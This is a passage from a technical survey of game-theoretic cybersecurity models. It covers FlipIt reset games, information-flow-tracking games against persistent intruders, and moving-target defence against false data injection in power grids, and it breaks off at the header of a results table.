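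The bracket is the attacker's average profit per attack. If it is positive, the attacker wants to attack more often, and if it is negative, the attacker should stop. In an equilibrium with attacks it must be zero, so $a = 1/(2K)$. The defender's best rate is where a slightly higher one would cost as much as it gained, which means $b/(2a^2) = k$. When $k < K$, the equilibrium is therefore

$$a = \frac{1}{2K}, \qquad b = \frac{k}{2K^2}, \qquad U_D = 1 - \frac{k}{K}, \qquad U_A = 0.$$

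With $k = 1$ and $K = 4$, the defender resets every eight weeks and the attacker attacks every 32 weeks. The attacker controls the system 12.5% of the time. The defender's payoff is 0.75, after subtracting 0.125 for that lost control and 0.125 for the resets.

The defender can do better by committing to a reset rate first, as in a Stackelberg game. If the defender resets slightly more often than every eight weeks and the attacker knows it, each attack gains slightly less than the four weeks it costs, so the attacker stays away and the defender nets almost 0.875.

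### What cheaper attacks do

Suppose better tools, perhaps AI agents, cut the cost of an attack to 1.25 weeks. The table also includes an attack cost of 0.5, which is below the defender's cost of 1. In that case, the attacker moves more often than the defender, and the two swap roles in the formulas.

| Cost of an attack | Resets | Attacks | Attacker's share of time | Defender nets | Defender nets by committing |
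|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every 8 weeks | Every 32 weeks | 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 1.25 | Every 2.5 weeks | Every 3.1 weeks | 40% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | Every 4 weeks | Every 2 weeks | 75% | 0 | 0.06 |

When the attack cost falls from 4 to 1.25, the defender resets about three times as often, but the attacker attacks ten times as often. Commitment then adds 0.40 to the defender's payoff, up from 0.125.

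As attacks get cheaper, the defender resets more often until an attack costs the same as a reset, and then less often, because the attacker would soon retake the system. When the defender commits to a reset rate, the change is abrupt. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that deterring the attacker is the defender's best commitment as long as an attack costs at least 0.54 times as much as a reset. When the ratio drops just below that point, the time between resets jumps from about 1.1 weeks to about 15, and the defender accepts that the attacker will have control most of the time. The defender in CyGym likewise stopped defending when defence became too expensive.

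Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise keeping the cost of resets low, for example by running servers as virtual machines that staff can rebuild from a clean copy. If an attack costs 0.5 and a reset costs 0.1, the defender can deter attacks by resetting just over once a week, for a net gain of almost 0.9.

To choose how often to reset, the defender has to know the attacker's cost, and overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. A defender who thinks attacks cost 1.25 when they cost 4 resets every 2.5 weeks and nets 0.60 instead of 0.875. A defender who makes the opposite mistake resets every eight weeks. The attacker's best reply is to attack about every 4.5 weeks, which leaves the defender with 0.15 instead of 0.60.

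### When the attacker learns the schedule

Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, against an attacker who learns nothing during the game, resetting a system at fixed intervals works better than any random schedule with independent gaps of the same average length. When gaps vary, an attack is more likely to land in a long one. If a reset is equally likely at every moment, an attacker who has just broken in keeps control for one full interval on average, compared with half an interval under a fixed schedule. To deter an attacker who needs an average of four weeks of control to justify an attack, the defender therefore has to reset every four weeks on average under the random schedule, instead of every eight under the fixed one.

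But an attacker that learns, each time it moves, exactly when the defender last reset the system can easily exploit a fixed schedule. After seeing one reset, it can strike immediately after each later one and control the system almost all the time. The defender can prevent this only by resetting more often than every four weeks, which nets the defender just under 0.75. Completely random resets do equally well, because knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next.

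The best reset schedule van Dijk and colleagues found combines a fixed wait with a random one. They searched by simulation, with ten runs of 100,000 time steps for each pair of strategies. With an attack cost of 4, the defender waits 4.8 weeks and then a random time averaging 2.2 weeks. The attacker's best reply is to stay out, and the defender nets 0.858. With an attack cost of 1.25, the two waits average 0.8 and 1.1 weeks, and the defender nets 0.475, against 0.20 for completely random resets. Nobody has shown that this is the best possible schedule. The simulations follow the game's rules, so they provide no evidence about real intruders.

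*QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to decide when to move based on feedback during play, and tests the method against opponents with fixed or random schedules.

### Resets that fail and systems with several parts

Van Dijk and colleagues suggest several changes that would make the game more realistic. In one, each side has a move that takes few resources and one that takes many. Installing a patch removes an attacker who used a published flaw, but only a full reinstallation removes one who used a zero-day.

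In another version of the game, moves succeed only some of the time. Suppose half of all resets fail and the defender cannot tell which. An intruder then stays for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half of one. If an attack is worthwhile only when it gives more than four weeks of control on average, the defender has to reset three times as often to deter it, every 2.7 weeks instead of every eight.

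*FlipThem*, by Laszka and colleagues, extends the game to several resources. It has two versions, one in which the attacker must compromise every resource and one in which a single resource is enough (*FlipDyn in Graphs*, 2024). An attacker who controls each of three servers 12.5% of the time, independently of the others, controls all three only 0.2% of the time but at least one 33% of the time. An attacker who needs all three would do better to time the attacks together, so the defender cannot rely on the 0.2% figure. Later versions limit how often the players can move or let the costs differ between resources.

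*FlipDyn* (2022) applies the idea to the control signals of a physical system, where the penalty for losing control depends on the system's condition at the time. It gives an exact solution for one-dimensional linear systems and an approximate one for larger systems. However, both players can always see who has control, which removes the main difficulty of an APT. The paper leaves partial observation to future work.

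### Insiders

Employees can weaken a defence that would otherwise keep outsiders away. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider who takes or leaks part of whatever the defender controls. The insider may be malicious (stealing for personal gain), corrupt (paid by the attacker) or careless, and the defender knows only the probability of each type. This Bayesian game has a formula for the equilibrium for some, but not all, combinations of costs.

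If the insider leaks a share $\gamma$ and attacks are expensive enough, the defender's payoff falls from $1 - k/K$ to

$$1 - \gamma - \frac{k}{K}.$$

With a 20% leak, the defender nets 0.55 instead of 0.75 when an attack costs 4, and 0 when it costs 1.25. The defender's best reset rate is still $1/(2K)$, because resetting a computer does not remove a disloyal employee.

Jiao and colleagues also find that more expensive resets can help a defender against a malicious insider. Suppose the insider steals 20% whenever the defender controls the system more than 80% of the time, and otherwise finds theft not worthwhile. If an attack costs 3.2 times as much as a reset, the defender has control 80.5% of the time, the insider steals and the defender nets 0.49. If resets become a third more expensive, the defender's share of control falls to 79.2%, the insider stops and the defender nets 0.58. A security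 manager should not make resets more expensive on this basis, since a small error in the estimated 80% would reverse the result.

In the model, the probability of a careless insider doesn't affect the equilibrium. This seems to be because the model is simplified to have one leak level for all three types, so a careless employee leaks exactly as much as would suit a disloyal one.

In 100 simulated cases with insiders of random types, the Bayesian strategy always served the defender better than strategies designed for one type, but Jiao and colleagues chose costs for which they had already proved this result. They also changed the attacker's strategy along with the defender's, so the comparison does not show how much a defender would gain by switching alone.

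### Experiments with people

Nochenson and Grossklags (2013), in *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, tested how well people time their moves. They recruited 310 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each played a practice round and five paid rounds of 20 seconds against a computer that moved at a fixed interval of one to five seconds. A move cost as much as one second of control earned.

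The best reply was to move just after the computer each time, which would have earned about 30 cents a round. A tie paid 10 cents. Participants earned an average of 11 cents, and the most anyone earned in a round was 28.

Participants who knew that the computer moved at regular intervals earned about 1.5 cents a round more than those who knew nothing. Those who also knew the length of the interval and the time of the first move earned about 1.4 cents more, but they improved faster. In the fitted model, a 30-year-old with all this information earns about 0.7 cents more each round than the round before, compared with 0.1 cents for one with no information. Older participants improved less, and people who enjoy effortful thinking did slightly better.

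Nochenson and Grossklags paid participants according to their lead over the computer, so making the opponent waste a move was worth as much as saving one. A real defender gains nothing directly from an attacker's expenses. Participants also had to react within seconds, whereas a company decides over weeks whether to reinstall its servers, usually without a running score. Grossklags and Reitter (2014) ran two online FlipIt experiments that also involved quick decisions with limited information. These results suggest that people are poor at finding a good schedule by intuition, which is a reason to calculate one in advance.

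### What each side really knows

Collins and colleagues object that FlipIt misrepresents what both players know. Attackers usually know which machines they control, and defenders usually have some evidence from logs and intrusion alerts, even if it is unreliable. Of the ten FlipIt papers that Collins and colleagues list under advanced persistent threats, four let the attacker see the defender's moves, and only one gives the defender even partial knowledge of the attacker's moves. All ten assume that both players know each other's payoffs.

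The first part of the objection means that FlipIt overstates how well long reset intervals work. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a stolen password can detect a reset by trying to log in. Such an attacker can break in again immediately and keep control until the next reset, so an attack that costs four weeks is profitable whenever resets are more than four weeks apart on average. The mixed schedule that netted 0.858 has an average interval of seven weeks, so it would not deter this attacker. The defender has to reset every four weeks and nets 0.75, or 0.20 if an attack costs 1.25 weeks. If the attacker needs two weeks to find a new way in, the interval can be two weeks longer. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) models this imbalance, with a hidden attacker, a defender whose moves are visible and limited budgets on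 both sides.

Alarms help the defender more the faster they reveal an intruder. Suppose an attack costs the equivalent of four weeks' control of the system and the attacker cannot see resets. Suppose also that monitoring has the same chance of finding an intruder each day, and that the defender resets the system as soon as it does. If discovery takes less than four weeks on average, attacks are unprofitable even without scheduled resets. Kutscher's median of 14 days across all cases would be fast enough, since it implies an average of about three weeks under this assumption. The 122-day median for espionage groups implies an average of about 25 weeks, so the defender would still have to reset every nine weeks, compared with every eight without alarms. Ignoring alarms therefore makes little difference for the attackers that FlipIt is meant to describe.

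If the defender resets after every alarm, one false alarm every four weeks lowers the defender's payoff by 0.25, twice as much as resetting every eight weeks would, although each reset also removes any intruder present.

A more serious problem is that FlipIt treats every week of control as equally valuable. Van Dijk and colleagues say that their network-wide version models attackers who want lasting control rather than those on a single mission. A spy who needs one afternoon to copy a company's designs gets most of the benefit long before the next reset. If the designs are worth as much to the spy as ten weeks of control, and an attack costs the equivalent of four weeks, even daily resets may not deter the first attack. The defender would have to recognise the intruder before the copying starts.

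## Persistent threats: tracking suspicious information flows

To stop a spy before the copying starts, the defender has to detect the intrusion in progress. An intruder's programs have to read files, start other programs and send data, and a computer can log all these steps. Dynamic information flow tracking uses these logs to follow data from suspicious sources through the machine. Between 2018 and 2020, Shana Moothedath, Dinuka Sahabandu, Radha Poovendran and colleagues developed a series of games to decide where to inspect that data. The games cover detection, although the tracking also helps with mitigation afterwards.

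### How tagging works

Tracking has three steps:

1. The system tags data from sources an attacker could use, such as network connections.
2. The tags spread with the data. If a program reads a tagged file and writes a new one, the new file gets a tag too.
3. At chosen points, the system inspects tagged data against a set of security rules, such as which programs may send data to which files.

If an inspection finds an attack, the tags show which components the attacker has affected, and the defender can reset or delete them.

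Tagging uses memory and storage, and inspection uses processing power. Tagging and inspecting everything slows the system and, because most tagged data is harmless, raises many false alarms, but tagging too little misses attacks. *A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the defender choose which data to tag, where to inspect it and which rules to apply. The defender can also remove tags from data that passes every rule, so that the tags don't spread through the whole machine.

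All the games take place on an information flow graph. Its nodes are running programs, files and network connections, and its links are the data flows in the log. The attacker starts at an entry point and must reach a target in each stage of the attack, in order. The first target might be a program that grants administrator rights, and the last a folder of confidential files. The defender needs to know the graph, the possible entry points, the targets and both players' payoffs.

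### A stochastic game with missed attacks

Sahabandu, Moothedath and colleagues (2020), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games*, model the contest as a stochastic game. The state is the attacker's current component and stage. In each step, the attacker moves to a neighbouring component or gives up, while the defender chooses one neighbouring component to inspect, or none. If they choose different components, the attacker moves on. If both choose component $u$, which has a miss rate of $FN(u)$, then

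$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - FN(u), \qquad P(\text{moves on to } u) = FN(u).$$

The attacker starts again from the beginning after being caught, giving up or completing the last stage, so the game never ends. Each player tries to maximise its average payoff per step. The payoffs below come from the paper's test, with the defender's listed first.

| Event | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
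| Attacker reaches the target | −30, 20 | −60, 40 | −90, 60 |
| Defender catches the attacker | 40, −20 | 80, −40 | 120, −60 |
| Attacker gives up | 30, −30 | 50, −50 | 70, −70 |
| Defender inspects a component | −1, 0 | −2, 0 | −3, 0 |

Missed detections affect how often the defender has to inspect. Consider only the last step before the first target, and suppose that giving up costs the attacker nothing. If the defender inspects the right component with probability $x$ and the miss rate is $f$, the attacker's average payoff from going ahead is

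$$20\bigl(1 - x(1-f)\bigr) - 20x(1-f) = 20 - 40x(1-f).$$

The attacker gains nothing once the inspection rate $x$ reaches $1/(2(1-f))$, where $f$ is the share of attacks that inspections miss. This threshold is 50% when inspections miss nothing and 62.5% when they miss 20% of attacks. If they miss more than half, even constant inspection doesn't deter the attacker.

The game models false detections only as the cost of inspecting the wrong component. That cost is the same whether the inspection clears a harmless flow or wrongly flags it, so the game leaves out the work of investigating false alarms.

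The payoffs also create some odd incentives. The defender earns 40 for catching the attacker in the first stage, but 50 for letting the first stage succeed and catching the attacker in the second, before deductions for inspections. The attacker loses more by giving up than by being caught, so it has little reason ever to give up. Under the payoff formula as written, the defender is penalised for a lost target only if it inspected nothing in that step. By inspecting the wrong component, it loses at most 3 and avoids a loss of up to 90. If the simulation followed the formula, the defender had a strong reason to inspect almost anything just before a target.

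A more basic simplification is that both players know the state, which contains only the attacker's flow. The defender's strategy can therefore depend on exactly where the attacker is and which stage the attack has reached, even though the defender supposedly can't tell whether a tagged flow is malicious. In the 2018 game, the defender did not know the stage.

### Inspecting a shared bottleneck

*Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2020) describes a more realistic situation, in which the defender follows several tagged flows, knows that exactly one is malicious and can inspect only one at a time. The paper proves that the game has an equilibrium in which the defender inspects only at a minimum cut, the set of components that blocks every route from the entry points to the target using the fewest resources.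 In this equilibrium, the attacker picks a route that crosses only one component of the cut, and the defender inspects each component of the cut with probability $1/\min\{W, r\}$, where $W$ is the number of flows and $r$ is the number of components in the cut.

Standard algorithms find a minimum cut quickly, but the number of states grows roughly as the number of components to the power $W$. With 299 components, three flows have about 27 million combinations of positions.

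A two-stage example shows why bottlenecks matter. An intruder has to get administrator rights and then reach the customer database. In each stage, the intruder must go through the command shell, the program that runs typed commands, and then through one of four other programs. These four are different in each stage. The defender loses 30 if the intruder reaches the first target and another 60 if the intruder reaches the second. Inspecting all the data at the shell adds 4 to the defender's losses, and doing so at one of the eight other programs adds 1. Each inspection catches the intruder 80% of the time, independently of the others.

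| Defence | Inspection cost | Intruder completes first stage | Intruder completes both | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| Half the flows at all eight programs | 4 | 60% | 36% | 43.6 |
| Every flow at all eight programs | 8 | 20% | 4% | 16.4 |
| Every flow at the shell | 4 | 20% | 4% | 12.4 |

For the same inspection cost, inspecting the shell works much better than spreading inspections across the programs, because the intruder can't avoid the shell. But a bottleneck is often busy, so inspecting it may cost more. If inspecting the shell cost more than 8, covering all eight programs would be better.

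The result also depends on whether the second inspection can catch an intruder whom the first one missed. If the shell's rules don't recognise the attack, an intruder who gets past them once will get past them again. The chance of completing both stages then rises to 20%, and the average total loss to 22. In that case, inspecting all eight programs would be better, provided their rules differ enough to fail on different attacks.

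Moothedath and colleagues' proof doesn't fully deal with this. The rules of their game give each inspection a fresh chance of success, but the formula for detecting the attacker along a route is

$$\bigl(1 - \textstyle\prod_i (1-p_i)\bigr)(1 - FN),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of inspecting component $i$. This counts the miss rate only once, however many inspections take place. A second inspection therefore adds nothing if the first was certain to happen, which favours defences that inspect each route in only one place.

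False alarms have a larger effect in this game than in Sahabandu and colleagues' version. The game ends as soon as the defender flags any flow, and the attacker wins if that flow is harmless, whereas a real analyst would dismiss the false alarm and keep looking. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a defender who inspected 200 harmless flows would have an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

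### Learning without known error rates

Defenders rarely know how often their inspections will miss an attack. *Stochastic Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Game using Supervised Learning* (2020) distinguishes earlier models that ignore detection errors, models that assume known error rates and models that treat them as unknown. Sahabandu and colleagues' method for unknown rates, RL-ARNE, uses reinforcement learning. It repeats the following steps in a simulation:

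1. Draw an action for each player from its current strategy, and record the payoffs and the next state.
2. For each player, compare the result with what the player expected.
3. Update the estimated value of the state and, more slowly, the player's average payoff.
4. Adjust the players' strategies more slowly still, in the direction that reduces what they could gain by deviating.

The comparison in step 2 is

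$$\delta = r - \rho + v(s') - v(s),$$

where $r$ is the payoff in this step, $\rho$ is the average payoff, and $v(s)$ and $v(s')$ are the estimated values of the old and new states. A positive $\delta$ means that the step went better than expected. The strategies change slowly enough for the value estimates to keep up with them.

Sahabandu and colleagues prove that RL-ARNE converges to a Nash equilibrium if the information flow graph has no loops. Without loops, every attack eventually returns to the start, whatever the players do, so an equilibrium exists and long-run average payoffs don't depend on the starting state. Where a real graph has loops, researchers can remove them by splitting a component into successive versions. The proof sets no limit on how many steps the learning takes.

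RL-ARNE has to combine both players' $\delta$ values during training, but a real attacker would never share theirs. The defender therefore has to train the strategy in advance against a simulated attacker with assumed payoffs. The algorithm doesn't use the miss rates directly, but the simulator needs them to determine whether each inspection succeeds.

A defender could estimate these rates by staging attacks. If inspections missed 20 out of 100 staged attacks, the true miss rate would probably be between 12% and 28%. In the one-step example above, the inspection rate needed for deterrence would then be between 57% and 69%. But a new kind of attack might have a very different miss rate.

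For attacks with several stages, the 2018 game uses a weaker solution, the correlated equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium is too hard to compute. In this equilibrium, a neutral mediator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player what to do, and neither player gains by disobeying. Moothedath and colleagues compute a local version, which treats each decision at each component as if a separate small player made it. A graph with 30 components and four stages has 181 of these players, plus one for every security rule.

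They prove that the computing time grows only with the square of the number of components and in proportion to the number of stages. However, the solution guarantees only that neither side gains by changing one decision at a time, so an attacker might still gain by changing an entire route. It also assumes that the attacker takes instructions from a mediator, which no real attacker does.

### Tests on recorded attacks

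The researchers used logs from RAIN, a system that records activity across a whole computer. They then cut the resulting graphs down to the parts relevant to the attack.

| Study | Attack | Stages in the game | Components before | Links before | Components after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moothedath and colleagues, 2018 | First day of a staged espionage campaign | 4 | About 132,000 | About 2 million | 30 |
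| Moothedath and colleagues, 2020 | Theft of files using stolen credentials | 1 | 299 | 6,398 | 17 |
| Sahabandu and colleagues | Ransomware on a Linux computer | 3 | 173 | 2,426 | 18 |

The espionage campaign was an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A fake email led the victim to a website with malicious advertising, which exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser. The attackers then explored the machine, installed a backdoor and copied data out. On the graph of this attack, both players' payoffs settled as the algorithm ran, and the defender's payoff fell as defence became more expensive. The test did not compare the computed defence with any other.

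In the file theft, the minimum cut had two components: sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, and a database file used by software that manages login sessions. Moothedath and colleagues simulated 1,000 attacks for each setting, choosing each attack's route at random from 13. Inspecting each of the two components half the time gave the defender a better payoff than inspecting them less often. Inspecting the minimum cut also gave a better payoff than inspecting cuts that required more resources, and those cuts did better than sets of components that left some routes open.

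Rules of thumb from earlier work selected six components to inspect. The real attack passed through three of these, but through only one component in the minimum cut. With the paper's miss rate of 20%, three independent inspections would catch 99.2% of such attacks, while one would catch 80%. The extra inspections could be worthwhile if a successful theft does enough damage.

In the ransomware attack, the intruder entered through one of two network connections, gained administrator rights, moved through the system, and then encrypted and deleted the user's files. RL-ARNE ran for 2.5 million steps, and its error was close to zero by the end. Sahabandu and colleagues compared the learned defence with one that chose actions at random and one that always inspected a target when the attacker was next to it. Of the three, the learned defence gave the defender the highest payoff and the attacker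 the lowest.

However, the attacker used the same equilibrium strategy against all three defences. By definition, no defence can do better against that strategy than the defender's own equilibrium strategy. The comparison therefore confirms that the algorithm worked, but doesn't show how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapted to each one.

The recorded data also adds less realism than it seems to. The researchers simplified each graph using the known entry points and targets of a past attack, information that a defender facing a new attack doesn't have. In the espionage case, they removed about 4,400 components for each one they kept, including most of the harmless activity that makes inspection burdensome and causes false alarms. In the file-theft study, the researchers themselves supplied the error rates. The logs provided realistic graphs, but the simulated attackers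 and inspections followed the model's assumptions.

### When there may be no intruder

The flow-tracking games assume that an attack is under way. In multistage Bayesian games, such as those of Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu, the defender starts out unsure whether a user is hostile and updates its estimate of that probability as the user acts.

Suppose 1% of users are hostile. The middle columns below show how likely each type of user is to take each action in a given week. The last two show the defender's estimate, after each action, of the probability that the user is hostile, first for an attacker who acts openly and then for one who requests administrator rights only as often as harmless users do.

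| Action | Hostile users | Harmless users | Estimate, open attacker | Estimate, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Requests administrator rights | 80% | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| Opens the customer database | 80% | 20% | 24% | 4% |
| Sends a large file outside | 70% | 1% | 96% | 74% |

If restricting a harmless user means a loss of 1 and leaving a hostile one alone means a loss of 9, the defender should act once the estimated probability that a user is hostile passes 10%. This rule stops the open attacker at the database. It doesn't detect the patient attacker in time to prevent them from getting as far as sending the file, but it makes them wait an average of ten weeks to request administrator rights, instead of just over one.

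Flow tracking shows where suspicious data has gone, and a Bayesian game shows how much evidence the defender needs before interrupting a user's work. If one user in 1,000 were hostile, the defender would estimate only a 3% chance that the open attacker was hostile at the database stage, and would not act until the file was leaving.

*Recent Developments in Game-Theory Approaches* (2023), a systematic review of 48 articles published between 2017 and 2022, found that researchers have also applied game theory to APTs in physical control systems, social networks and transport. It notes that studies report inconsistently which solutions work and which fail, so the number of published models is weak evidence of how well they perform.

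Collins and colleagues list seven models of multi-stage attacks among the 26 APT studies they examined, in addition to the descendants of FlipIt. They recommend that future models include uncertainty about what the attacker can do and use unreliable signals from intrusion detection systems. Tagged flows could provide such signals. Hammar and Stadler's defence already uses alerts in this way, and Le and Stadler's 2026 defence uses network traffic.

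## False data injection: changing the power grid's line settings

In false data injection, the attacker deliberately falsifies the evidence, whereas intrusion alerts and system logs can be unreliable by accident. An attacker who knows a power grid well can choose false readings that fit the operator's model of it perfectly. The operator can respond by changing the grid's line settings so that readings designed for the old model no longer fit. Lakshminarayana, Belmega and Poor (2020), in *Moving-Target Defense Against Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids via Game Theory*, use a zero-sum game to decide which changes are worth their cost. The method makes attacks detectable by a test that control centres already run, but it does not repair their effects.

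### Why the false readings fit

The control centre models its readings as $z = H\theta + e$, with the voltage angles now written as $\theta$, and estimates the angles by weighted least squares,

$$\hat\theta = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z,$$

where $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters. Liu and colleagues explain how to choose the threshold for the residual test. When meter errors follow a normal distribution, the squared residual has a known distribution, so the operator can calculate the threshold that gives any desired rate of false alarms.

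False data of the form $a = Hc$ pass the residual test because they shift the estimate by $c$ and leave the residual unchanged. If $H$ changes, data built from the old $H$ are no longer guaranteed to pass.

Suppose a grid has one unknown angle, two meters and no noise, with $H = (1, 2)$. If the true angle is 3, the meters read 3 and 6. The attacker adds 1 and 2, so the control centre receives 4 and 8, the same readings an angle of 4 would produce. If the operator has changed the grid so that $H = (1, 1.5)$, the true readings are 3 and 4.5, and the same false data change them to 4 and 6.5. No angle produces both readings, and the best fit, 4.23, leaves a residual of about 0.28.

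With noise, the chance of detecting the attack depends on the size of the change. If each meter has a typical error of 0.1 and the operator accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the test detects this attack 79% of the time. If the operator had changed the second number only from 2 to 1.9, the residual without noise would be 0.05 and the detection rate would be about 8%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

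An attacker who intercepts the readings can run the same test with the old $H$ and notice that genuine readings no longer fit it. The operator therefore has to change the grid again before the attacker learns the new settings. Based on earlier experiments, Lakshminarayana and colleagues suggest that hourly changes are frequent enough.

Operators already use distributed flexible AC transmission system (D-FACTS) devices to steer power and reduce losses. These devices change a line's reactance, which determines how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle between its ends. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) gives 20% to 50% of a line's normal reactance as the typical limit on such changes. It assumes that the operator encrypts the commands to the devices, since an attacker who could read them would immediately know each new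 setting.

### Hiding a cut line

In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers on Ukraine's power grid, causing outages that lasted several hours, and blocked telephone lines to hide the attack. *Moving-Target Defense for Detecting Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Belmega and Poor, 2019) cites this case as a warning of a more general threat, in which an attacker disconnects a line and uses false readings to hide the disconnection.

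After the cut, the grid has a new matrix $H_p$ and new angles $\theta_p$, but the control centre still uses $H$. The attacker adds $a = (H - H_p)\theta_p$, so the control centre receives

$$H_p\theta_p + e + (H - H_p)\theta_p = H\theta_p + e,$$

which fits its model. In practice, the attacker reports the power that the missing line would be carrying if it were still connected, and adjusts the readings at both ends to match. This requires the line's reactance and the difference in angle between its ends. The attacker can find the difference by following any other route between the two ends, multiplying each line's reactance by its power flow and adding up the results.

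Suppose the attacker cuts the line from A to B, and one unit of power now travels through C instead. The lines from A to C and from C to B have reactances of 0.1 and 0.2, so the difference in angle between A and B is 0.3. If the missing line has a reactance of 0.15, the attacker should report a flow of 0.3/0.15 = 2 units. But if the operator has raised the reactance between A and C to 0.12, the true difference is 0.32 and a report of 2 units no longer fits, because the flow should be 2.13 units.

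The cut line and the other route form a loop, and changing any line in the loop makes the attacker's calculation wrong. The operator therefore needs at least one device in every loop. The lines without devices then form a spanning tree, which connects every bus (a point where lines meet) without any loops. A grid with $N$ buses and $L$ lines needs $L - N + 1$ devices, or seven for a standard test grid with 14 buses and 20 lines. For the 118-bus grid, Lakshminarayana and colleagues list 62 devices, although the formula gives 69 for its 186 lines. The difference may come from counting parallel lines as one, but two parallel lines also form a loop, so one of them would still need a device.

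Many spanning trees are possible, so the method ranks lines by how strongly their reactance affects the cost of generation. It puts devices on the most influential lines that satisfy the loop rule, so the devices also help to reduce everyday costs. A standard algorithm finds this placement quickly, even for large grids. If the attacker can read only some of the meters, the operator needs fewer devices because many routes are useless to the attacker. In one 24-bus example, a single device was enough.

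### From protecting meters to changing lines

Earlier games about false data concerned meter readings. *Bad Data Injection Attack and Defense in Electricity Market* (Esmalifalak, Shi and colleagues, 2012) presents a zero-sum game, tested on a five-bus grid, in which the attacker falsifies readings to make lines look more or less congested, which changes electricity prices. Neither the attacker nor the defender can cover every meter, so the equilibrium gives the share of the time that each should spend on each one. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (Sanjab and Saad, 2016) models several attackers, each weighing the profit from manipulated prices against the cost of the attack.

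In Lakshminarayana and colleagues' game, the defender chooses which lines to alter and the attacker chooses which line to cut, if any. Altering lines costs money because it moves the grid away from its cheapest settings. Let $C(d, a)$ be the lowest cost of running the grid when the defender alters the set of lines $d$ and the attacker cuts $a$, with 0 meaning that a player does nothing. The defender's payoff is

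$$u_D(d,a) = \begin{cases} C(0,0) - C(d,0) & \text{if the test detects the cut,} \\ C(0,0) - C(d,a) & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases}$$

and the attacker's is $-u_D$. An undetected cut pushes power onto other lines. If they overload, the operator has to use more expensive generators or disconnect customers.

As an example of how this determines the defence, suppose an undetected cut costs the operator 10 on a busy line and 2 on a quiet one. Protecting only the busy line costs 1, and protecting both costs 4. The table shows the operator's total extra cost.

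| Defence | Attacker cuts the busy line | Attacker cuts the quiet line |
|---|---|---|
| Protect nothing | 10 | 2 |
| Protect the busy line | 1 | 3 |
| Protect both | 4 | 4 |

Protecting both lines is wasteful, since protecting only the busy one never costs more than 3. The best defence is to protect the busy line 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average cost of 2.8 whichever line the attacker cuts. If losing the quiet line did no harm, the operator should always protect just the busy one, at a cost of 1. If losing the quiet line also cost 10, the operator should always protect both.

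The operator needs an accurate grid model to calculate these costs, and even to run the residual test. It doesn't need to know the attacker's goal, because the zero-sum equilibrium caps the average cost whatever that goal is, as long as the attacker can only make the cuts included in the model.

However, the cap depends on payoffs calculated on the optimistic assumption that the test always detects a cut to a protected line and the operator reconnects the line before the cut does any damage. But the residual test only shows that something is wrong. Lakshminarayana and colleagues leave finding the cut line to future work, so even a detected attack could do serious damage.

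### Learning the equilibrium with EXP3

The 2019 version of the game used the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which needs the full table of payoffs and can take exponentially long in the worst case. The 2020 version uses EXP3, a learning rule for a player who sees only its own payoff after each round, and not what the opponent did or what other actions would have earned:

1. Start with the same probability for every action.
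2. Draw an action $s_t$ and observe its payoff $u_t$.
3. Estimate the payoff of every action $s$ as
$$\hat u_t(s) = \frac{u_t\,\mathbf{1}\{s = s_t\} + \beta_t}{p_t(s)},$$
where $p_t(s)$ is the action's current probability and $\mathbf{1}\{s = s_t\}$ is 1 for the action drawn and 0 for the others.
4. Add $\eta_t \hat u_t(s)$ to the action's running score $G_t(s)$.
5. With $K$ actions, set the next probabilities to
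$$p_{t+1}(s) = \frac{\gamma_t}{K} + (1-\gamma_t)\frac{e^{G_t(s)}}{\sum_r e^{G_t(r)}}.$$

Dividing by the probability in step 3 corrects for the player trying some actions less often than others. If an action has a 20% chance and a payoff of −3, its estimate (ignoring $\beta_t$) is −15 when the player draws it and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true payoff of −3. The small bonus $\beta_t$ limits the effect of random swings in these estimates, $\eta_t$ sets the speed of learning, and $\gamma_t$ keeps the player trying every action occasionally.

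If both players follow the rule with suitable settings, their average probabilities approach a Nash equilibrium. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds. The rate is the same if the players observe their payoffs with random noise that averages zero.

Lemke–Howson is a weak baseline for EXP3, because linear programming also solves a known zero-sum game in polynomial time. EXP3's real advantage is that it needs less information, but an operator would find that hard to use. In the test, EXP3 took up to 10,000 rounds to converge. If the operator changed reactances once an hour, that would take almost 14 months, and the game would change every day as demand changed. The operator would also have to leave important lines unprotected at times to learn what happens. A simulation can run 10,000 rounds quickly, but it needs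 the payoffs, and an operator who has those can use linear programming.

### Detection and savings in simulation

Lakshminarayana and colleagues tested the defence on simulated grids with 14, 39 and 118 buses. Changing the reactance of every line with a device by 10% to 20% detected hidden cuts with very high probability in most cases. The defence also worked against two attacks on the 14-bus grid that cut several lines at once, and in tests with the full nonlinear equations for power flow. On the 14-bus grid, it detected every cut tested when seven devices were placed by the loop rule, but just a few when the seven were placed at random or only to reduce generating costs.

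They tested the game itself only on the 14-bus grid, with reactance changes of 15% and attacks on one line at a time. The table shows the increase in operating cost.

| Demand | Lines altered at equilibrium | Cost at equilibrium | Cost of altering all seven lines |
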